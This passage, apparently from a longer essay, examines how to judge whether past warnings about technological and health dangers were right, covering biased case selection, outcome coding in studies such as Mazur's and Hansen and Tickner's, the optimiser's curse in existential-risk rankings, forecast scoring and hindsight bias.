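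Its chapter on the Fukushima nuclear accident contains a more useful comparison. Many people had apparently warned that Japan's standard precautions against tsunamis were inadequate. At least one was believed, and as a result one nuclear site was adequately protected. Comparing the warning that succeeded with those that failed could show what makes officials listen. The reviewer was disappointed that Clarke and Eddy found no difference except that the person who was believed may have been more confident, or louder.

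The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) also contains only dangers that authorities were slow to act on. The agency says the editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that had turned out to be unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged, so the volume left the subject out.

That result deserves more weight than another list of missed dangers, because industry had a strong motive to find needless precautions. When a motivated search finds nothing, the likeliest explanation is often that there is little to find. Here, though, much must have depended on which examples the editors considered suitable, because ACSH's list of alleged examples had been in print since 1998. The agency's second volume later examined 88 alleged false alarms.

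### What a biased search is worth

Alexander's tank comparison at Astral Codex Ten shows why an example is weak evidence if someone went looking for it. He supposes that a war depends on a hundred factors as important as the tanks. Two evenly matched armies will each be better at some of them, so a supporter of either side can always find an advantage to report.

Warnings drawn at random can be much stronger evidence than warnings found by searching. Suppose one person thinks that 95 per cent of warnings come to nothing and another thinks that 50 per cent do. If ten warnings drawn at random all came to nothing, they would favour the first view by about 600 to 1, or 28 decibels, which is close to Fairfield and Charman's threshold for decisive evidence. But if someone searched through 200 warnings for ten that came to nothing, those ten would favour neither view, because there would be about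 190 to choose from on the first view and about 100 on the second, more than enough either way. The two lists of ten could be identical, so a reader needs to know how the compiler found the cases to judge how strong the evidence is.

People who search for cases could make their examples informative by reporting how many warnings they checked. Ten failed warnings out of eleven would be strong evidence that such warnings usually fail, while ten out of 200 would be strong evidence that they usually don't.

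### Mazur's 31 warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur took his cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 book cataloguing public controversies over technology, rather than choosing them himself. The catalogue served as a sampling frame, a list or rule fixed in advance that supplies the cases. Mazur used 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, on subjects including fluoridation, DDT, nuclear weapons tests and the contraceptive pill.

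Using an old list has a great advantage because Lawless could not have chosen the cases for how they looked thirty years later, when the verdict on many of them had changed. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 invalid, then looked for features, visible from the start, that separated the two groups.

The clearest sign of a true warning was its source. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared in isolation than if the news was already full of other health scares. The amount and style of the coverage made no difference. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in *Resources*, quotes Mazur as finding that warnings that sources or journalists had worked hard to publicise "were no more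 or less likely to be valid" than the rest.

These are only tendencies. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT had neither of the promising features. She wrote as a journalist and a citizen, with some scientific training but no post at a research institution, and *Silent Spring* appeared soon after a false alarm over cranberries and a true one over thalidomide. Few people would now say that ignoring her would have been right.

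Thirty-one is also a small number of cases. Even if Lawless's catalogue were a random sample, a valid share of 18 in 31, or 58 per cent, would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 41 to 74 per cent. The evidence for Mazur's features is weaker still, because he looked for them in the same cases he used to show that they work. If an analyst tries enough features on 31 cases, some will separate the true warnings from the false ones by luck. Testing his features on a new set of warnings would show how much of their success was luck.

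### Correcting for what got onto the list

The catalogue was also not a random sample, because Lawless collected controversies. He would have missed a warning that everybody accepted quietly, or a scare that was over in a week. A reviewer for the library magazine Choice, quoted on the bookseller's page for Mazur's book, noted that nobody has made a comparable study of warnings that got no publicity, went unheeded and later proved true.

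It is easy to calculate how much such gaps matter. Suppose that there were T true warnings and F false ones in all, and that a fraction a of the true ones and a fraction b of the false ones got onto the list. The list then contains aT true warnings and bF false ones, so

observed odds = true odds × (a / b)

where the true odds are T/F. To recover them, an analyst divides the observed odds by the ratio of the inclusion rates. Mazur's observed odds are 18 to 13, or about 1.38. If true warnings were three times as likely as false ones to get into the catalogue, the true odds are 0.46, which makes 32 per cent of all warnings valid. If false ones were three times as likely to get in, the odds are 4.15 and the share is 81 per cent.

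| Who was likelier to get onto the list | Share of all warnings that were valid |
|---|---|
| True warnings, by 10 times | 12% |
| True warnings, by 3 times | 32% |
| Neither | 58% |
| False warnings, by 3 times | 81% |
| False warnings, by 10 times | 93% |

A threefold bias is plausible for a list that depends on publicity, and it does more damage than the small size of the sample. Adding cases doesn't help, because a catalogue of 3,100 warnings with the same bias would give the same wrong answer with a much narrower margin of error. The formula also can't correct a collection that admits only one kind of outcome. In a list of panics, *a* is zero, so the observed odds are zero whatever the true odds are, and recovering the true odds would require dividing by zero.

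Mazur's findings about sources hold up better than his total. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of scientists' warnings and 25 per cent of advocates' warnings are true. The odds that a warning is true are then 3 to 2 for scientists and 1 to 3 for advocates, so the scientists' odds are 4.5 times as good. If true warnings from either source are three times as likely as false ones to be on the list, the observed odds become 9 to 2 and 1 to 1. The scientists' odds are still 4.5 times as good, because the bias multiplies both by the same factor. But the percentages change to 82 and 50, so scientists appear to be right about 1.6 times as often as advocates, rather than 2.4 times.

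This works only if the bias is the same for both sources, which may not be true of Lawless's catalogue. A mistaken paper from a university laboratory might be forgotten after a few colleagues criticise it, while a mistaken campaign becomes a public controversy. The catalogue would then omit more of the scientists' errors than of the advocates', and scientists would seem more reliable than they are.

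### When the record begins and ends

Researchers also choose which years a study covers. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, whose account of inflation in Chile stopped in 1961. Prices had risen by 84 per cent in 1955 and by 33 per cent in both 1958 and 1959, but by only 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Hirschman thought inflation would come under control as competing groups learned that their struggle over shares of the national income was futile. Figures up to 1972 give no sign that the groups had learned this, and hyperinflation followed. Geddes thinks a more cautious observer would not have relied on two unusual years, especially when Chile had just elected a conservative president determined to stabilise prices.

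People who distrust warnings often cite a bet between the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb*, and the economist Julian Simon. In 1980 Simon bet that raw materials would become cheaper, and let Ehrlich choose which ones. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals worth $1,000 in all. If the inflation-adjusted price of the metals rose over the next ten years, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich and his colleagues would. By 1990 it had fallen by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.

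The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them, so the famous result depended a good deal on the starting date. But the reruns are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they may seem, because the periods overlap. A period that begins in 1950 shares nine of its ten years with one that begins in 1951, so a century contains only about ten separate bets. Winning most of the reruns also would not have made Ehrlich right about famine, since metal prices are a poor measure of how many people are starving.

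Ending a record early can make true warnings look false, but not the reverse, because a warning without a date can still come true after the record ends. An analyst who treats every unfulfilled warning as a failure will therefore count too many failures, and the error will be largest for recent warnings and slow harms. A list of needless scares compiled in 1940 could easily have included leaded petrol, which had then been on sale for seventeen years.

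### How a danger becomes the one to test

People also select the present danger that they compare with historical cases. They discuss extinction by AI, and seldom extinction by supervolcano, largely because somebody compared many threats and ranked AI near the top.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, argues that this process exaggerates the leading threat. The blogger, who writes under that pseudonym, is applying the optimiser's curse: when someone ranks options by noisy estimates, the option at the top will tend to be one whose estimate was too high. Suppose that threat A has a true probability of 0.25 per cent and threat B of 1 per cent. An evaluator overestimates A eightfold, at 2 per cent, and gets B nearly right, at 1.1 per cent. A then heads the list because of the error.

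titotal built a simulation to see how large the effect could be. It has four steps:

1. Draw the true probabilities of 100 threats from a power law, in which a tenfold increase in probability makes a threat ten times rarer.
2. Multiply each by a random error, large enough that about a third of the estimates are wrong by a factor of more than 100.
3. Pick the threat with the highest estimate and compare that estimate with the truth.
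4. Repeat several thousand times.

With 100 threats, the estimate for the top threat was about 60,000 times too high in the median run. In one run, the evaluator estimated a risk of 6.64 per cent when the true figure was 0.00002 per cent. With ten threats, the estimate was about 1,000 times too high in the median run.

The ranking exaggerates threats most when there is little evidence about them. In another version, estimates were typically off by one order of magnitude for the well-studied half of the threats and by two for the speculative half. The leading speculative threat then looked 175 times as dangerous as the leading well-studied one, when the well-studied one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one. titotal points out that Ord put the existential risk from AI at about 100 times the risk from nuclear war.

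titotal posted the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the most popular reply came from a reader called dan.pandori, who thought the choice of parameters fully explained the result. In the model, the true risks span about two orders of magnitude and the errors about eight, so the ranking consists mostly of error. titotal reran the model with more varied true risks and somewhat smaller errors, and the top estimate was still more than 100 times too high.

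A little algebra shows what the two are disagreeing about. Suppose that the number of threats falls off as a power law with exponent α (titotal uses 2) and that the natural logarithm of the error has standard deviation σ. For an estimate well above the smallest threats on the list, the best correction is to divide it by

e^((α − 1)σ²)

With α at 2, an evaluator who is usually within a factor of ten of the truth should divide their estimate by about 200, and one who is usually within a factor of three should divide by about 3. Because σ is squared, modest disagreements about how accurate the estimates are lead to large disagreements about the risk. titotal infers a large σ from surveys in which experts differ by many orders of magnitude. That is reasonable evidence of large errors, though, as dan.pandori says, the average of many estimates may be less noisy than any one of them.

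The correction also assumes that very probable catastrophes are extremely rare among the threats people consider. titotal admits that the argument is most likely to go wrong here. Power laws describe the sizes of earthquakes and wars, but nobody has data on the probabilities of different kinds of extinction. Much of the result therefore comes from a prior belief that almost every threat is very improbable, and someone who believed that probable threats were more common would make a smaller correction.

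Another reader, Jack_S, objected to applying the model to AI. He argued that several people identified the danger independently, often long before anyone ranked or quantified it, and that the estimates have since been tested against evidence, such as what AI systems can now do in cybersecurity. The model has no step in which evaluators learn anything. titotal replies that the groups who agree about AI influenced one another, so an early overestimate could have spread among them. Both accounts could be partly true, and judging which matters more requires historical work on who came to the worry by their own reasoning and who picked it up from others.

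Even if titotal is right about the exaggeration, the top-ranked threat may still be the best one to work on. MaxReith, another participant, noted that when all the estimates are equally noisy, the best strategy is to choose the highest, however inflated it is. The ranking becomes unreliable when some estimates are much noisier than others, and then a well-studied danger with a lower estimate can be the better choice.

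## Deciding whether a past warning was right

To calculate how often past warnings were right, an analyst needs a fairly chosen list of warnings and a rule for labelling each one true, false, partly true or unresolved. This rule is called outcome coding. For each warning, the analyst has to decide exactly what the claim was, by what date the harm should have occurred, and how much harm is enough to count the warning as fulfilled.

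Whether a past warning was right can depend on how an analyst words the claim. Guo said people had once considered electricity the end of the world. According to Palladium, ordinary people in cities began to see technology as a major force only from about the 1860s, when trains, mass production and electric light entered their daily lives. Fears of electricity from the following decades are easy to find, but predictions that it would end the world are not. In 1889 a supposedly low-voltage wire killed a New York lineman named John Feeks, and his body lay smouldering in the overhead cables for most of an hour. New Yorkers demanded that the companies bury their wires. Their warning was true if coded as "overhead wires will go on killing people", but an analyst who codes it as "electricity will end the world" records a false alarm that nobody seems to have raised.

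### The search for needless regulation

The European Environment Agency's first volume left out needless precautions because it lacked suitable examples. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reports a search for such examples. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter in the agency's second volume, explains the method and lists every case.

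They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called needless. Most came from a few books, including Mazur's and the ACSH list of unfounded scares.

The researchers counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" if it passed two tests. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and acted against it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Second, later evidence must show with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. "High confidence" means 67 to 95 per cent on the scale they took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. To judge the evidence, they looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization,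 then for national reviews, and only then for individual journal articles. When expert panels disagreed, the researchers usually did not count the case as a false positive.

Four of the 88 cases passed. Counting the labels in their list gives these totals:

| Label | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | 32% | Damage to the ozone layer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | 36% | Mobile phones |
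| Alarm on which regulators took no action | 11 | 13% | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | 8% | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | 7% | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | 5% | Saccharin |

Nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal kind of food poisoning. American regulators decided against a ban and in 1978 made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. ACSH calls the episode an unfounded scare. Hansen and Tickner think it looks like smart management of a real problem, which seems right.

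The four false positives were all American:

- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had more maize planted because it expected a disease, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin much of the harvest for a second year.
- In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate everyone against swine flu after twelve soldiers at Fort Dix fell ill and one died. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came.
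- In 1977 the government required a warning label on saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats, apparently by a mechanism that doesn't matter in humans.
- From the late 1960s the Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to approve irradiated food, which later reviews found safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner show that people who compile lists of needless scares are often careless about what they include. They also conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, and that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators missed. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they examined only cases that somebody had already complained about and had no matching sample of missed dangers.

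### How the rule changes the count

The study measures needless regulation, so it leaves out false warnings that regulators didn't act on. One was the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and ten of the original article's thirteen authors withdrew their support for its findings. The claim isn't one of the four because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

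Some of the other alarms that were not followed by regulation were true. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many of the women who used it. But suppose an analyst counts all eleven as false, and also counts the unsettled cases as false because nobody has proved any harm.

| What the analyst counts as a false alarm | Cases | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators acted, and later evidence indicates no such risk | 4 | 5% |
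| The same, plus alarms on which regulators took no action | 15 | 17% |
| The same, plus cases that scientists have not settled | 47 | 53% |

A campaigner could defend the top row and an industry lobbyist the bottom one without disagreeing about a single laboratory result.

The gap is so wide because showing that something is harmless takes much longer than raising a doubt about it. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Most expert reviews in the 2000s found that mobile phones probably did no harm to people who had used them for less than ten years. But several found too little evidence about longer use, and a few small studies had found slightly more brain tumours of certain kinds among long-term users. Hansen and Tickner therefore left the case open. An analyst who asked only which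 view the evidence favoured would probably have called the alarm false. Longer studies have since become possible, so even an analyst using Hansen and Tickner's rule might now choose a different label.

Other collections use other rules. Mazur classifies the 1959 cranberry scare as a false alarm. Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved, and they label the link between hormone replacement therapy and breast cancer a real risk. The review article *Health Scares* includes hormone replacement therapy in its table of scares. The labels are compatible because the article defines a scare by the gap between perceived and actual risk, and people can exaggerate a real danger.

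Second-hand smoke appears three times among the 88 cases. Hansen and Tickner call its link with lung cancer a real risk and its link with hearing problems unsettled. For breast cancer, they say that critics who called the alarm false had defined the risk too narrowly. A broader definition makes sense for a regulator, who cares about all the harm that smoke does, but less sense for someone checking how reliable warnings are. If smoke doesn't cause breast cancer, a warning that it does was wrong, even though smoke causes lung cancer.

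### Cox's objection

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, calls the project an excellent idea but objects to how the researchers used the label "real". He argues that they applied it to highly uncertain risks without evidence of any actual or potential harm. For instance, they counted assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that fears of dioxin were justified. They also treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause. Under such criteria, a nonexistent danger can count as real, and Cox offers this as another explanation for why they found so few false positives.

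To see how this could happen, suppose people raise alarms about 100 harmless substances. By chance, 30 of them show an association with harm. Another 10 have enough good studies to show with high confidence that they are safe, and the remaining 60 stay uncertain. An analyst who accepts an association as proof of danger but requires high confidence to declare a substance safe will report 30 real risks, 60 open cases and 10 false alarms, even though all 100 alarms were false.

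Hansen and his co-authors responded in the same issue of the journal. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, and that judging whether a regulation is excessive is highly subjective. They remain confident in the main finding because they examined so many cases. But more cases can't correct a sorting rule that is biased towards one label, just as they couldn't correct the bias in Lawless's catalogue.

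Still, Cox's objection weakens some of the study's conclusions more than others. If half of the 28 risks classed as real were false alarms, which is more than he claims, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 18, or 20 per cent of the 88 alleged false alarms. Most of the 88 would still not be proven false alarms. But if Cox is right, many of the "real" risks should move to the unsettled group, which is already the largest. The study would then support neither the claim that precaution is usually needless nor the claim that it seldom is.

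### Right about the effect, wrong about its size

Whether the warning about acid rain, one of the 28 real risks, was right depends heavily on how an analyst words it. Sceptics wrote in the 1990s that acid rain posed little or no threat to America's forests, lakes, crops or people. A government assessment in 1996 found that most forests were not known to have suffered, but some very sensitive ones had, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. It added that the damage might spread if pollution didn't fall. The warning was therefore true if it said that acid rain can damage forests, but false if it said that acid rain was already destroying them across the country.

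Hansen and Tickner give the corn blight the opposite label, although the facts are similar. The blight returned in 1971, as the Department of Agriculture had predicted, but it did much less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. In both cases the harm was real but smaller than some people feared, so a consistent rule would give them the same label.

Swine flu is hard to code for a different reason. It is unclear whether the virus could have spread widely in 1976. If it could have and happened not to, the warning was not a false alarm. Experts at the time believed that no new strain of flu had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and Hansen and Tickner admit that, even with hindsight, the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong. But British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, of whom four had minor symptoms and none had anything worse, and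 their conclusion that a pandemic was very unlikely would, if right, make the warning false.

For anyone estimating existential risk, the size of the predicted harm is the most important part of a warning. An analyst who counts a warning as true as soon as any of the predicted harm occurs will credit people who predicted catastrophe whenever something fairly bad happens. But if the full predicted harm is required, a forecast of ten million deaths that was followed by seven million counts as false, just like the warning about railway madness. Recording the predicted and actual harm separately avoids both problems, as long as the person giving the warning said how large the harm would be.

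People can also agree about what happened and disagree about whether it was bad. algon33 uses this point to defend several notorious prophets of doom. Socrates argued that books would harm people's memories, and people do recite much less poetry from memory than they once did. They also sing together less often, and children roam alone less often. On this view, many old warnings look foolish only because later generations stopped valuing what they lost.

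Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes an early opponent of printing, a writer named de Strata, who complained to the Doge of Venice that printers were flooding the market with cheap, suggestive books, and that even young girls were learning sinfulness from Ovid. Cheap books did bring Ovid to far more readers, including girls, but hardly anyone now minds. The warning was true by de Strata's values and false by modern ones, so an analyst has to decide whose values to use or record only the factual prediction.

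This choice hardly matters for human extinction. It matters more for the other kind of existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential, because people who disagree about what humanity should become will also disagree about whether it has lost that potential.

Critics of algon33's essay replied that it was easy to find equally well-known warnings that failed, such as the fear that Dungeons & Dragons would turn players into satanists. Others questioned the causes, since people often blame a new law or invention for a change in morals that was already under way. In those cases the predicted change happens, but the warning is still wrong about its cause. One reader also pointed out that all the examples concerned moral or social decline, while the essay began with existential risk. The decline of memorised poetry, for example, is almost no evidence about warnings that everyone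 will die.

### Warnings that are still open

Analysts can err in opposite directions when a warning is still open, meaning that it has neither come true nor failed. Suppose people gave 200 warnings at the start of 2001, each with a 30 per cent chance of coming true. Half predicted harm by the end of 2010 and half by the end of 2030, and the harm was equally likely to occur in any year up to the deadline. By the end of 2010, about 30 of the first hundred and 10 of the second hundred will have come true, and the other 90 of the second hundred will still be open.

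| How the analyst treats the open warnings in 2010 | Calculation | Apparent share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as false | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Leaves them out | 40 of 110 | 36% |
| Leaves out every warning with a 2030 deadline | 30 of 100 | 30% |

Only the last method gives the right answer. The analyst must discard ten warnings that have already come true, even though this feels wrong, because keeping them while dropping the 90 open ones gives early successes too much weight.

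Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that even perfect forecasts can look bad when judged too early. In his simulation of 100,000 events, a forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Until all the deadlines had passed, the forecaster's probabilities seemed too low, because the record already contained the events that had happened early but not the ones that would miss their deadlines.

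He found the same bias in real data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Of 2,018 questions whose answers were known by August 2024, 35 had deadlines after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done in 2021. Although these questions made up only 1.7 per cent of the total, including them raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to what forecasters had predicted, by 1.47 percentage points. The bias could be much larger in a collection of warnings about technology, many of which have distant deadlines.

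Lehmann suggests that forecasters give a separate probability for each year, so that others can check the forecast at any time. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake forecasts for California that covered the next thirty years without giving yearly probabilities. In 2019 an earthquake of magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the forecast had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10 per cent. That earthquake alone doesn't show that the forecasts failed, because the whole set can't be fairly tested until 2038 unless someone assumes that the risk was the same every year.

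Most warnings about technology have no deadline, so an analyst who counts only warnings whose deadlines have passed will lose most of the sample. Inventing deadlines is worse, because the analyst is then partly testing those deadlines rather than the warnings. It is better to measure what share of warnings had come true after ten years, twenty years and so on, counting at each interval only warnings that are at least that old. This method cannot settle whether warnings about slow dangers were right.

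Warnings about AI since 2023 show all these difficulties. That year, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and many researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction, but neither gave a date for any catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years. Nobody can call that forecast a failure before 2043. Its success wouldn't prove that such systems are dangerous either, because the forecast is only about what they can do. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI, but they give no date, so nobody can judge whether they were right until someone builds it.

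People who accuse AI researchers of raising false alarms often choose the wrong claim to test. Some count proposals to regulate AI models above a certain size as predictions that models of that size would cause a disaster. But people can want precautions against a danger they think is unlikely, as the Asilomar scientists did. Others cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first thought too dangerous to release, but OpenAI was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not the end of the world.

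In an article by the German broadcaster DW, the historian Christian Vater accepts worries about jobs as rational but calls it "panic" to predict that machines will take over the world in the near future. He may have good reasons to think the prediction unjustified, but that would be a judgement about the evidence for it. An analyst who recorded this judgement as the warning's outcome would be using a belief that the warning is false as evidence that such warnings are false.

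Warnings about smaller harms from AI should be labelled separately from warnings of extinction. Teachers complain that language models are weakening students' ability to learn, a worry that Transformer compares with de Strata's. Researchers can test that claim within years. If it proves true, the people who gave the warning deserve credit, but it will be as uncertain as before whether the warnings of extinction are right.

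### What happened when people scored old forecasts

Forecasts by futurists are a good test of whether outcome coding works in practice, because several people have tried to score them in bulk. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) examined exercises that had forecast ten years or more ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. The forecasts were often too imprecise to judge, the information needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find, and forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence. He also complained that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible rested on anecdotes.

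Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, later asked the research firm Arb to try again with three science-fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. As he explains in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, they had become famous for entertaining fiction rather than accurate predictions, so choosing them did not select for forecasters who had been right. Arb ignored the fiction and gathered 475 files covering about a third of their non-fiction. It extracted and scored hundreds of predictions, most of them for at least thirty years ahead, and rated the difficulty of each from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on).

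Asimov and Clarke each got about half of their predictions right, and Heinlein about 35 per cent. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

These percentages mean little without the difficulty ratings. In 1964 Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, which was far from obvious. Some of Heinlein's successes were much easier, such as the prediction that nobody would travel through time. Warnings have the same problem, since anyone could have a perfect record by warning every year that cars will kill people. The difficulty ratings are also a matter of opinion, and when Arb lowered the rating of one correct prediction, Karnofsky disagreed. He also admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good score.

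Other attempts have produced very different accuracy rates. Karnofsky mentions two studies with rates of 76 and 37 per cent, and Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Kaku may be a much worse forecaster than Asimov, or Luu may be a much stricter judge than Arb, but Kaku's and Asimov's scores alone can't show which. Luu gives no percentage for three other futurists because John Naisbitt's predictions were too vague to score, Buckminster Fuller had made too few, and most of Jacque Fresco's were too far in the future.

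Leaving out vague predictions can make a score look much more certain than it is. If 30 of a writer's 100 predictions were right, 30 were wrong and 40 were too vague to judge, the score is 50 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 70. The vague ones are probably not a random selection, because people who are unsure of a prediction have a reason to word it loosely. A writer who warns of a particular harm by a particular year risks being counted as raising a false alarm, and can avoid that risk by making a claim that can't be proved wrong, such as that a technology will have terrible consequences.

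## How knowing the outcome distorts the reading of a case

Even a warning that names a precise harm and a deadline is hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known. Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more foreseeable than it was. It makes false alarms look silly and true warnings look obvious, and it leads people to overlook the evidence available at the time.

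### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

*Hindsight Bias*, a review of the research (Roese and Vohs, 2012), separates the bias into three parts. For example, after a bank collapses, a commentator who had put the chance of collapse at 10 per cent may misremember having said 30 per cent. The commentator may also come to think that a bank with such debts was bound to fail, or may feel that they saw the collapse coming.

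People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. The bank's managers may call the collapse inevitable but insist that nobody could have foreseen it, because that spares them blame. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who had some control over a bad outcome play down how foreseeable it was, while bystanders exaggerate it. A historian who interviews both the officials who ignored a warning and the campaigners who watched them do so should expect both errors.

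Learning from outcomes is not a bias in itself. A doctor should use a patient's latest X-ray to plan treatment, but can't fairly use it to blame a colleague who saw only an earlier one.

Outcome bias is the related error of judging a decision by its result. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 using short stories. In one, a surgeon chose to operate despite an 8 per cent chance that the patient would die. Participants rated the decision as better if the patient lived than if the patient died. They had been told the risk, so they can't have been wrong about how likely death was. Calling the Asilomar precautions foolish because the organisms proved harmless is the same mistake.

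### A war with four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in experiments he published in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 1975, reprinted 2003) describes the best known of them, in which students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account described advantages on both sides. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they fought bravely on ground that suited them, and most of the British commanders suffered minor defeats.

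One group of students read only this account. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true one) | 34% | 57% |
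| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Students thought whichever ending they heard was more probable, including the three endings that never happened. The ending they heard also changed which facts they thought important. In a Hebrew-speaking class, students who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers had learned caution only after defeats 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, on average. Those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

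Fischhoff obtained the same result with a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in psychotherapy. Telling people an outcome raised the probability they gave it in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The 23-point rise for a British victory was the largest of the 24, so quoting only that figure exaggerates the effect. On average, telling people an outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it, which is an increase of about 3 decibels on the scale that Fairfield and Charman recommend.

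Some of this increase might be reasonable. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. Someone who draws two of each and then another blue one should conclude that blue was somewhat more likely than it had seemed. Similarly, a British victory is evidence that the British were stronger than the account suggested.

Two further experiments ruled out this explanation. Fischhoff told new groups of students an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. When he asked others who knew the ending to guess how students who didn't would answer, the gap was 8.7 points. The students apparently didn't realise how much the ending had influenced them, or couldn't undo it.

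People also misremember their own written forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes for each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, and then asked which of the events had happened.

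After about two weeks, 67 per cent of students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. After three to six months, the figure was 84 per cent. For events they believed had not happened, only 57 per cent overall mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is too close to half to rule out chance. Many students missed the second session, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

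### How large the effect is

Later studies mostly found a moderate bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, about 65 per cent of people who know the outcome will give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't. Without bias, the figure would be 50 per cent. The effect was larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, so the overall average may overstate the bias in historical cases.

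*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of from none to about a quarter of people, depending on the circumstances.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The other failure, from 2024, also looked at depressive symptoms and reported its result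 in nearly the same words, so the two may not be independent.

These failures are a good reason to doubt that every short account that includes the outcome will produce a large bias, and to treat the doubling of the odds in Fischhoff's experiments as a rough guide. They don't outweigh the other studies, which found the bias with many different methods.

The bias can also affect expectations about the future. In a 1977 experiment, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff asked people how likely a scientific result was to recur if someone repeated the study. People who had learned the first result were more confident it would recur than people who had only imagined getting it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants and an effect size of 0.40. Readers who learn that one warning came to nothing may likewise become too sure that the next one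 will also come to nothing.

### Silly alarms and obvious warnings

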